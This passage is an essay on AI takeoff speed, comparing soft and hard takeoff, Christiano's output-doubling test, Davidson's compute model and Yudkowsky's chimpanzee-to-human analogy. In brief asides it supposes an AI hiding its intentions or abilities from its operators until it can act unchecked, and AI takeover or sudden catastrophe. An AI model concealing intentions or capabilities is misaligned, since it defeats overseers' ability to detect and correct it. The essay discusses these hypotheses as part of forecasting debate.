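# Soft takeoff and the chimpanzee-to-human analogy in AI forecasting

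## What soft and hard takeoff mean

The human brain is about three times larger than the chimpanzee brain, but the two have much the same parts and arrangement, and the species diverged only about seven million years ago. Yet humans have built spacecraft, while chimpanzees make simple tools out of twigs. AI forecasters disagree about whether AI could make a similar leap, in which a small change to a system of little practical use produces one that can transform the world. Most writers who raise the comparison use it to argue against *soft takeoff*, the view that AI will pass from modest to transformative power through a series of stages with visible effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the opposite view, *hard takeoff*, has cited the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees as one reason to expect it, according to the entry on takeoff at LessWrong, an online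 forum that hosted much of this debate.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level or economically modest ability to far beyond it. Forecasters distinguish it from *timelines*, which refers to how long it will take for advanced AI to arrive. In a *soft takeoff*, AI passes through intermediate stages that each have large, visible effects. In a *hard takeoff*, a system far more powerful than its predecessors appears before AI has had much effect. Soft takeoff is also called slow, gradual or continuous takeoff, and hard takeoff is also called fast or discontinuous takeoff or, informally, "foom".

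Matthew Barnett wrote the survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after discovering that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had supposed. He found more than ten definitions. Much of the confusion comes from using the same words for four different questions: how long the takeoff lasts, how smoothly AI improves, whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest, and how much the economy changes along the way. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

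### Four questions behind the words

Calendar time is the most natural reading of "slow" and "fast". The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. His clock starts when a system is roughly at the human level and stops when its intelligence is vastly greater than that of all humanity put together. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives the formula behind his thinking about speed:

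rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort stays constant while improvement gets harder, progress slows. If the AI itself supplies more and more of the effort, progress speeds up, unless recalcitrance grows just as fast.

In the LessWrong entry, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades, and a hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom but "hard" on LessWrong. The start and end of a takeoff are also vague. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, complains that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most tasks) and "superintelligence" are both slippery terms.

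Some recent work uses research milestones to define the start and end of takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how to verify limits on AI development, takeoff starts when a model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every domain. The paper adopts an 18-month estimate for this period from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assuming that a lab goes at full speed and uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety. These endpoints are more definite, though an AI that surpasses every human scientist is still well short of Bostrom's endpoint.

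The smoothness of a takeoff is distinct from its speed. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. She measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and a single new system adds 100 points, that gain equals ten years of earlier progress. Barnett conversely defines a takeoff as continuous if powerful AI develops roughly in line with an extrapolation from the past.

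The weakness of judging takeoff against past trends is that the result depends on which period is chosen. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a careful forecaster in 1800 who extended the old trend would have badly underestimated the new century's progress. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, treats continuity as a measure of surprise and points out that a fast takeoff can be continuous, while a slow one can contain sudden jumps.

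Whether a curve looks smooth also depends on what one plots. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the best-known exchange on the subject, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, although nobody can measure it directly. The underlying rate of progress is constant, but in the year when the IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes.

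Takeoff scenarios also differ in whether one project pulls far ahead or many advance together. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008. In Yudkowsky's foom scenario, a single system quickly becomes so capable that the rest of the world cannot control it. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a small set of projects, would get that far ahead of everyone else. As Barnett notes, Hanson also thought that AI could make the world economy double on a timescale of months. The broad takeoff he argued for could therefore be very quick, though people often classify his position as "slow takeoff". The usual labels are *unipolar* (one system or organisation dominates) and *multipolar* (several keep pace). A fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome more likely, since rivals have less time to catch up, but speed alone does not determine the outcome.

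Economic effects can diverge from all of these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a case in which AI research accelerates inside the laboratories before much of the result reaches the economy, so outsiders would see little of the takeoff. Several writers have therefore proposed defining takeoff by outcomes in the world. Tobias Baumann would track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises, which avoids having to decide when a machine has reached "human level". Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. Once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields, she would count how many years of progress at the old human pace occur in each calendar year.

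The chimpanzee case bears mainly on how smooth progress is and how large its effects are. The step from ape to human looks fairly ordinary in brain size but looks like a leap in impact on the planet, since the living animals closest to humans have far less than a tenth of the human impact. The case is much less informative about calendar time, because evolution and engineering proceed at such different speeds, and less informative still about competition between AI companies. The analogy therefore challenges soft takeoff in the sense that AI somewhat weaker than the transformative kind will already matter a great deal.

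### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend) and the leading advocate of soft takeoff, made the most widely used attempt to make this precise. His 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" proposed a test based on world output, the total value of everything the world's economies produce. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Otherwise takeoff is fast, though Barnett adds a third category, "no takeoff", for people who think output will never double in a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still uses Christiano's test to explain the two terms.

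An economy that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The test is therefore whether world output grows by an average of at least 19 percent a year for four years before it grows by 100 percent in a single year.

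Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, reads the word "complete" in the test as requiring that the slower doubling finish before the faster one begins. Without that condition, almost any explosion in growth would pass the test, because one year of enormous growth also doubles output over the four years ending with that year.

Three invented growth paths show how the test works. The third column gives the factor by which output rises over the four years just before the first year in which it doubles.

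| Path | Growth in successive years | Rise over the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 20, 25, 30, 40, 70, 110% | 3.87 | Slow (soft) |
| Sudden jump | 3% every year, then 150% | 1.13 | Fast (hard) |
| Late climb | 3, 3, 10, 30, 100% | 1.52 | Fast (hard) |

The steady climb easily qualifies as a soft takeoff, because output has already multiplied by 2.73 by the end of the fourth year, two years before the first annual doubling. In the sudden jump, the world economy grows by 13 percent over four ordinary years and then by 150 percent in one, which is the kind of growth people have in mind when they talk about foom.

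The late climb is harder to judge. It looks gradual on a graph, and anyone living through the years of 10 and 30 percent growth would know that something extraordinary was under way. But it still fails the test for a slow takeoff, because output rises by only 52 percent in the four years before the doubling year. If a year of 40 percent growth is added between the 30 and 100 percent years, the path passes, because four years at 3, 10, 30 and 40 percent multiply output by 2.06. That one extra year changes the label from "fast" to "slow", though the two worlds would feel much alike to the people living in them.

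*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still have no major effect on world output until it was close to transformative, because it starts as such a small part of the economy. A reply in the discussion tests this with a simple model. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI went from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, so the total went from about 1 to 2. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that is a full doubling over four years, and the path just qualifies as a soft takeoff.

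The dividing line between passing and failing the test is AI output tripling each year. If human output stays at 1 and AI output *a* multiplies by *g* each year, the total doubles in a year when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), that is, when *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). If AI output quadruples each year, the doubling year begins when AI output is half of human output. The total has then reached only 1.5, so the path fails. If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the total has reached 3 by the start of the doubling year, and the path passes comfortably. Growth is smooth in both cases. The model leaves out *complementarity*, the extra output that people and machines produce by working together, which would bring the economic effects forward and make a pass more likely.

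Past economic growth gives some sense of how demanding the test is. Kokotajlo checked estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years to see whether each doubling in *n* years came after an earlier doubling that took 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier span of 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse. By this measure, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

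Anyone can apply the test using published statistics, without agreeing on what counts as AGI, but output can lag far behind capability. Yudkowsky's objections, as Astral Codex Ten reports them, include that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work, and that a capable AI might hide its abilities until it no longer had to. In either case, capability could rise smoothly while world output stayed on its old trend. A failed test would then show that the visible stages were missing, but not whether the technology itself had jumped.

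### Why "slow" misleads

The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, tend to arrive sooner than a sharp one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. The post objects to the term "slow takeoff" because people who hear it for the first time will assume that it means more calendar time, as its writer long did.

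In a soft takeoff, AI changes the world well before superintelligence exists, but those changes need not come soon. Someone can expect a soft takeoff that starts in thirty years.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than people ordinarily expect the economy to change. The steady climb in the table counts as slow, yet world output grows almost tenfold in six years. CeSIA cites Christiano's comparison to an industrial revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. If the original took about 150 years, the faster one would take between 18 months and 15 years. On the "slow" view that Cotra sketches, the world goes from automated science to unrecognisable technology within years. On the "fast" view, AI improves itself beyond comprehension within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days.

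Reaching AGI soon is different from jumping from there to superintelligence, though people also confuse these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that even an aggressive forecast such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, may be consistent with gradual takeoff.

Readers of the LessWrong complaint proposed many replacements, including smooth and sharp, long and short, and plain statements of duration such as "a months-long takeoff". Each has its critics. One commenter objected that "smooth" and "soft" still suggest that ordinary people would have time to orient themselves, when they might not. The objection is fair, but "soft" at least makes no direct claim about duration.

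### A most likely course

People who defend soft takeoff mostly defend it as a *main-line scenario*, the course they think most likely and plan around, while giving other courses real probability. Christiano, for example, bases his case largely on the idea that a slightly worse version of a powerful technology usually comes first and is already useful, yet Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The person who replied with the tripling model first put the chance at 30 percent by the doubling test, then later raised it to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of that probability lay in worlds close to the boundary, like the late climb, and very little in worlds where a transformative AI arrives out of nowhere.

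Christiano now says that much faster gains in AI capability are likely within the next year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. He makes this claim in lectures presented to a wider audience in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). The claim is about calendar time, and someone can make it and still expect every stage on the way to have large effects. But it does make the doubling test harder to pass, because the sooner the explosive year comes, the less time there is for four years of 19 percent growth before it.

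A forecaster who puts the odds at two to one in favor of soft takeoff can accept the human leap over other apes as some evidence for hard takeoff. The chimpanzee argument matters to this forecaster if it shifts those odds, even if it does not prove that AI will make a similar leap.

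## The case for soft takeoff as the most likely course

Two-to-one odds on soft takeoff come mostly from an argument about the AI that exists just before an extremely capable one. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, started from a general observation about invention: it is easier to work out how to do something slightly badly than to work out how to do it well. His case for AI has three premises:

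1. Before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one.
3. Many groups with money want those gains, so someone will build and use the slightly worse AI as soon as it pays.

The slightly worse AI has its own slightly worse predecessor, to which the same reasoning applies. Repeating the step gives a series of systems whose effects start early and grow.

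Christiano also argues from financial incentives. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. The cheaper AI would also have given its owner a large military advantage over everyone still saving up for the better one. A hard takeoff requires that everyone missed these opportunities or that they never existed.

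He extends this to generality, the ability to solve problems in domains a mind was neither selected nor trained for. If generality is very useful, designers will give up speed and spend more to get it as early as possible. The first general AIs should therefore be slow, expensive and rather weak.

### Precursors that do almost nothing

Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse AI will probably come first, but he thinks it may have very little effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript of his line-by-line comments on Christiano's essay and the debate that followed. His main objection is that a precursor can contain 95 percent of the ideas behind a technology without having even 10 percent of its impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not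 prototypes that flew 80 percent slower. An almost-critical version of the first nuclear reactor did exist, but only about an hour before the critical one.

Small advances in AI can have large effects in two ways. A small technical advance can produce a large gain in ability, as Yudkowsky thinks happened with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A small gain in ability can also produce a large change in what happens. For example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of its intentions from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would probably catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide all of them.

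These examples show that Christiano's second premise does not follow from his first, and Yudkowsky claims no more than that. They are weak evidence of how often a nearly finished technology is nearly useless, because he chose them as cases where it was.

Christiano's reply is mostly about competition. He expects individual AI projects to improve suddenly all the time, for example when a team learns a training trick it had been missing. But he thinks the best system in the world rarely does, because the teams at the frontier have already made the easy improvements. He attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field in which individual programmers had held the record, and he thinks even that jump amounted to only a few years of progress. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected spending to reach something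 like trillions before takeoff, which would make the industry much harder to surprise.

His argument therefore depends on how gradually spending grows. He said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if $1 trillion were spent in a single year after $100 billion in all of prior history. He also said that he would not have much confidence in his prediction if a full takeoff came as early as 2025, since the industry he was imagining would not have had time to grow.

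Yudkowsky doubts that even trillions of dollars would go to the right projects. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could know but few do. People were spending plenty of money on better ways to travel when the Wright brothers built their Flyer, but hardly any went into similar machines. In the same way, the AI that matters most could be an odd prototype at the edge of a huge industry, and one group could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. Christiano answers that if this were common, products worth $100 billion a year should also be appearing suddenly.

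I find it hard to see how either could win this argument in the abstract.

 

Competition makes surprises rarer only in approaches that people are already pursuing, so Christiano's case is strongest if the first extremely capable AI is a better version of a product that companies already sell.

### Jumps in past technologies

The broadest search for sudden advances in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. Grace and her colleagues gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and readers' suggestions. For each candidate, they chose measures with usable historical data, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came.

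They counted jumps of 10 years or more, called those of 100 years or more "large", and judged a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall plainly outside it.

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

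About a third of the trends therefore contained a large, robust jump, but this overstates how common such jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for discontinuous technologies. Even in this sample, trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 3 percent chance in any thirty-year period. That figure is rough because some of the trends cover many centuries with poor records. Neither of the two AI cases showed a jump of even ten years. One was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, which the researchers could compare with only two earlier years of data.

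This supports soft takeoff as a starting assumption, but some of the exceptions work just as Yudkowsky describes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains one of them, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of a fast ocean liner. Aeroplanes got faster each year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Steady progress in speed and range had produced a jump of about 350 years' worth of progress in how quickly anyone could carry a weapon across the ocean.

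Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, however, so aeroplanes already had other uses. A technology can improve suddenly on one measure after years of visible effects elsewhere, which is compatible with soft takeoff.

Large jumps can also have small effects. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month. Nuclear weapons are a much better precedent for hard takeoff. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several features that might explain the jump, including a newly discovered source of energy, a sudden and massive investment, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount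 of material. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about whether AI has anything like that minimum.

### Ordinary growth until the end

Christiano's essay describes hard takeoff as world growth going from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that in his main-line scenario, growth stays at around 5 percent until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

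He expects early AI to have little effect on measured economic output because regulation and slow adoption already hold back so much of the economy. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little.

Christiano thinks this underestimates how much of the economy AI could improve without much permission, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments may block new construction, but he thinks it's unlikely that all of them will. He also thinks AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just by attracting money that companies already spend on technology research.

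The two forecasts are hard to tell apart in advance because Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth right up to the end. One possible sign is a year of 10 percent growth in the world economy, which Christiano thought very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said his own view did not rule out such a year, but that if AI were clearly the cause, it would look much more like Christiano's scenario. The absence of such a year does much less to distinguish the forecasts, since both men expect ordinary growth for a while.

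### AI that improves AI

The best-known argument for hard takeoff is based on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. Christiano accepts that this leads to runaway growth, but argues that AI will first help a little with improving AI, then become mediocre at it, and only later become great at it.

In the 2021 conversation he imagined AI that makes the whole field of AI research go twice as fast. It might take another six months for the pace to double again, then three months, and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total time is

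6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

No step in this series is a jump, but an unlimited number of doublings would fit into one year if physical limits didn't stop the series somewhere. Christiano's reply therefore describes a process that is gradual but not necessarily long. Any four-year doubling of world output would have to start well before AI had doubled the pace of research.

Yudkowsky thinks feedback loops have thresholds, and his example is again the nuclear pile. If each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones, a population of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, only 0.2 percent more, the population grows about 22,000-fold.

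Astral Codex Ten objects that AI has no equivalent of neutron loss, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold. This goes a little too far, because easy improvements can run out, and the process will fizzle if each improvement makes possible less than one more of the same size. The same essay argues more persuasively that each breakthrough will take fewer hours of human work as AI improves, and that going from a thousandth of an hour to none will make almost no difference. A sudden change at this point would require AI that can do all of AI research to arrive before any AI that can do only two thirds of it. Yet in some laboratories, interns do much of the work and need a brilliant professor only for the hardest parts.

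Christiano also expects AI to take over from human researchers when it improves itself about as fast as they improve it. If AI could double its own capability in ten seconds, an earlier version that took a year to do so should already have overtaken the humans. Yudkowsky is not sure that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress well enough for this comparison to mean much.

Christiano allows one exception. If people refuse to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later change their minds, he thinks a hard takeoff is very likely, because unused ability would have built up in the meantime.

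Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical than either of them. It describes AI tools that are already transforming engineering and research jobs, but argues that self-improvement, though real, does not lead to fast takeoff.

### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the speed of a gradual takeoff in his 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. According to a later Astral Codex Ten essay, he estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects AI that greatly surpasses humans to follow within another 1 to 12 months.

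The model ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson had to guess how much more of it the 100 percent system needs than the 20 percent system. Differences between human brains suggested a factor of less than 10, while the gap between the AI of the time and a human-level system allowed for a factor of up to a billion. He spread his estimate between these extremes, with the most weight around 10,000. In his median scenario, effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. AI's contribution to research shortens this, which roughly explains the three years.

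The feedback can be very strong because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson gives an example in which doubling the quality of AI software takes 4 million years of human research. A company that has just trained a human-level AI could run 100 million copies with a tenth of the computing power it used for training. Dividing 4 million years by 100 million copies gives about two weeks, but Davidson estimates that the first doubling would take about a month.

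Those copies might spend much of their time waiting for chips, experiments or people. Davidson handles this with a standard formula from economics, which in a simplified version with two inputs is

output = (*b* × *S*^ρ + (1 − *b*) × *A*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *A* is the work that AI does, *S* is everything AI cannot supply, *b* is the weight of *S*, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson uses ρ = −0.5, which makes replacement difficult. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. A hundredfold increase in AI work then raises output only 3.3 times, and no amount of AI work can raise it more than fourfold. But if AI learns to do more of the tasks, so that *b* falls from a half to a tenth, the limit on output rises from 4 to 100 times its starting level. The bottlenecks slow progress a great deal at first and much less as automation nears completion, which produces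 visible intermediate stages and then a very fast finish.

The full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, and Davidson ran it many times with values drawn from a range for each. The dates it produced now look implausible. He guessed that investors would start treating AI as a major priority around 2034, which the Astral Codex Ten essay already considered far too late. The explosion in the model was less sensitive to the inputs, but it disappeared if adding researchers hardly sped up research, or if bottlenecks were much worse than economists usually observe.

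However, Davidson's model is weak evidence that takeoff will be soft, because it assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, which is much of what Yudkowsky disputes. Davidson's estimate that takeoff would last three years applies only if it is gradual. The calculation no longer applies if someone discovers a kind of AI that works far better than current methods.

The AI Futures Project's more recent estimate of 18 months defines the start and end of takeoff by AI's research ability rather than by the share of jobs it can do, so this takeoff could finish while people still did much of the world's work. Even Davidson's three years are shorter than the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. For Davidson's scenario to count as soft, the doubling would probably have to begin before AI could do 20 percent of jobs.

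### Soft first, then hard

Some forecasters expect progress to be soft until AI crosses a threshold and hard after that. In one version, AI becomes steadily more useful until it can do science and engineering without human help. Its speed of thought helps little while people still have to do part of the work, but once they don't, that speed starts to drive progress and superintelligence arrives within a year. *Soft-hard takeoff* suggests separating what happens before takeoff from the speed of the takeoff itself, and questions whether Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about that speed at all.

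This view counts as soft on Christiano's test if world output has already doubled over four years by the time AI reaches the threshold. It also allows for a leap like the human one late in a takeoff that began gradually. Its weak point is Christiano's argument about overtaking, because an AI that can improve itself very quickly should have a slower predecessor that had already taken over the research.

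The stated odds depend partly on where people draw the line between soft and hard takeoff. In the discussion around the 2021 debate, Christiano put soft takeoff at 70 percent and hard takeoff at 30 percent, close to the one-in-three chance of a hard takeoff that Astral Codex Ten later reported. Kokotajlo, using an intuitive definition, put soft takeoff at 30 percent and hard takeoff at 70 percent. He said he would put hard takeoff at about 85 percent by the doubling test. That test sets a high bar for soft takeoff because people must use early AI on a huge scale, regulators must let them, and superintelligence must not arrive during the four years. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's odds were 5 percent soft, 80 percent hard and 15 percent something else.

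After the debate, users of the prediction site Metaculus lowered their estimate of the chance of Christiano's version of soft takeoff by about 4 percent, to 69 percent. In a small survey of readers, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky. These figures are several years old, and they measure what people found convincing at the time more than anything about AI.

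### Warning time and rivals

In a soft takeoff, AI is obviously transforming the world before the most dangerous systems exist. Researchers can test AIs slightly below the human level, and governments have some time to respond. In a hard takeoff, most people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, so researchers must work out safety methods in advance with nothing comparable to test them on. Astral Codex Ten concludes that people who expect a soft takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right beforehand and more about being able to influence governments and companies.

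People may not use a warning well. Yudkowsky points to Covid, when rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but not that it is safer in every respect. By the time the most capable AI arrives, weaker systems will already have changed the economy and probably politics, so plans made for today's world may no longer work.

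A soft takeoff also seems to mean more competitors. On a common view, other projects will always be only slightly behind the leader, and they can trade for its technology, steal it or form alliances against it, so no one would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take over the world.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project could still gain a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff. If the takeoff runs 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth about thirty years of ordinary industrial progress, and he argues that thirty-year leads have been enough for one nation to dominate others. The leading project could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret. The argument fails if discoveries also leak ten or more times faster than they used to.

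A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he improves the original argument, explains the flaw and revises his overall view. If technology advances fifty times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution, a six-month lag is equivalent to a twenty-five-year lag then, unless the rival can copy the leader's discoveries about as fast as the leader makes them. A rival could fall that far behind, but this calculation alone doesn't show that the leader could dominate it.

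## The chimpanzee argument, premise by premise

Christiano's case for soft takeoff depends on slightly worse versions of a powerful technology already being very useful. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the chimpanzee, and the argument he builds on it has four premises:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ little in size and design. The next section compares the two brains.
2. The difference in what the two species have achieved is enormous, and it came fast. The section on culture looks at when the achievements came.
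3. The small difference in brains caused the large difference in achievement. The sections on culture and on what evolution selected for test other explanations.
4. AI development could cross a similar step. The section on whether AI could have its own version of the leap tests this in principle, and the section on AI progress to 2026 tests it against events.

If all four premises hold, a modest improvement to an AI could produce a sudden leap in what it can do. The premises don't establish how likely such a leap is. That depends on how much we can infer from one evolutionary case, which a later section covers.

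### From Engelbart's mouse to the Moon

The comparison entered the takeoff debate in an argument about how far a small team can get ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 exchange that opens with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson compared it to a real team under Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and wanted to use each new tool to build better ones. Humans had displaced chimpanzees, farmers had displaced hunters and industry had displaced farming, so Hanson asked whether Engelbart's head start should have let him displace industry. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community as well as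 a few key insights.

Yudkowsky compared AI to two takeovers that came before farming and industry, by the first self-replicating molecules and by human brains. He thought farming and industry were the wrong comparisons. He thought brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed mainly because each improvement did more to help produce the next.

Later that month, in *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence. They argue about some hominids who have just started to talk. Believer predicts that these creatures will design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like that. Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with the hominids, so whatever hominids can do with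 ideas, chimpanzees should do 95 percent as well.

Believer has no firm answer to this but lists some possibilities. Learning might compound during childhood. Slightly better abstraction might allow a much faster search for solutions. Or thinking might have a critical threshold, so that adding one missing part greatly increases ability.

Yudkowsky told readers that the main point of the dialogue was to counter *absurdity bias*, the habit of dismissing a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. He did not offer it as a forecast, and he told readers that AIs are not like humans. One reader answered that the dialogue made a radical change seem possible without making it seem probable, which is a fair summary.

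Hanson, commenting on the dialogue, argued that chimpanzees never caught up because useful mutations in early humans could not spread to another species. People can copy one another's inventions, and he thought this had kept any one group of farmers or manufacturers from pulling very far ahead. This is a good objection to the idea that a single AI project will win, but a weaker one to the idea of a leap, since several projects could make one at about the same time.

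In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the comparison directly against him. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 percent of the environmental impact. He asked where one could find chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10 percent of the way to the Moon, or a non-human primate that can drive a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person.

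The chimpanzee example shows that a mind can have most of the ingredients of human intelligence and none of the results. But the 95 percent figure in the 2008 dialogue referred to genes, and nobody knows how to measure the share of the human brain's workings that chimpanzees have. A high overlap also tells us little about whether performance will be similar, since a program that shares 95 percent of its code with a working program may not run at all.

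The Moon landing also took a civilisation; no human could have done it alone. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so the Moon landing makes the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain look larger than it is. He still thought the individual difference was essential. He doubted that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

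Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to the first chapter, treats humans as evidence that such thresholds exist and infers that AIs can probably cross them too. According to the page, nobody understands what happened in human brains well enough to say how near AI is to a threshold. Making a model three or four times larger might be enough, as with chimpanzee and human brains, or AI may need an entirely different architecture.

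This claim is more cautious than the rhetoric about spaceships suggests. It makes a sudden leap hard to rule out but gives no reason to expect one at any particular time.

### Returns on cognitive investment

The most careful version of the argument is in Yudkowsky (2013). *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks about the *returns on cognitive investment*, meaning how much additional thinking ability one gets for each additional unit of effort spent on improving a mind. The investment can be computing power or research into better algorithms for AI, while for evolution it is natural selection over many generations, together with the energy that a larger brain consumes. In recursive self-improvement, an AI reinvests its gains, and high enough returns produce runaway growth.

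Yudkowsky argued that human evolution doesn't fit the
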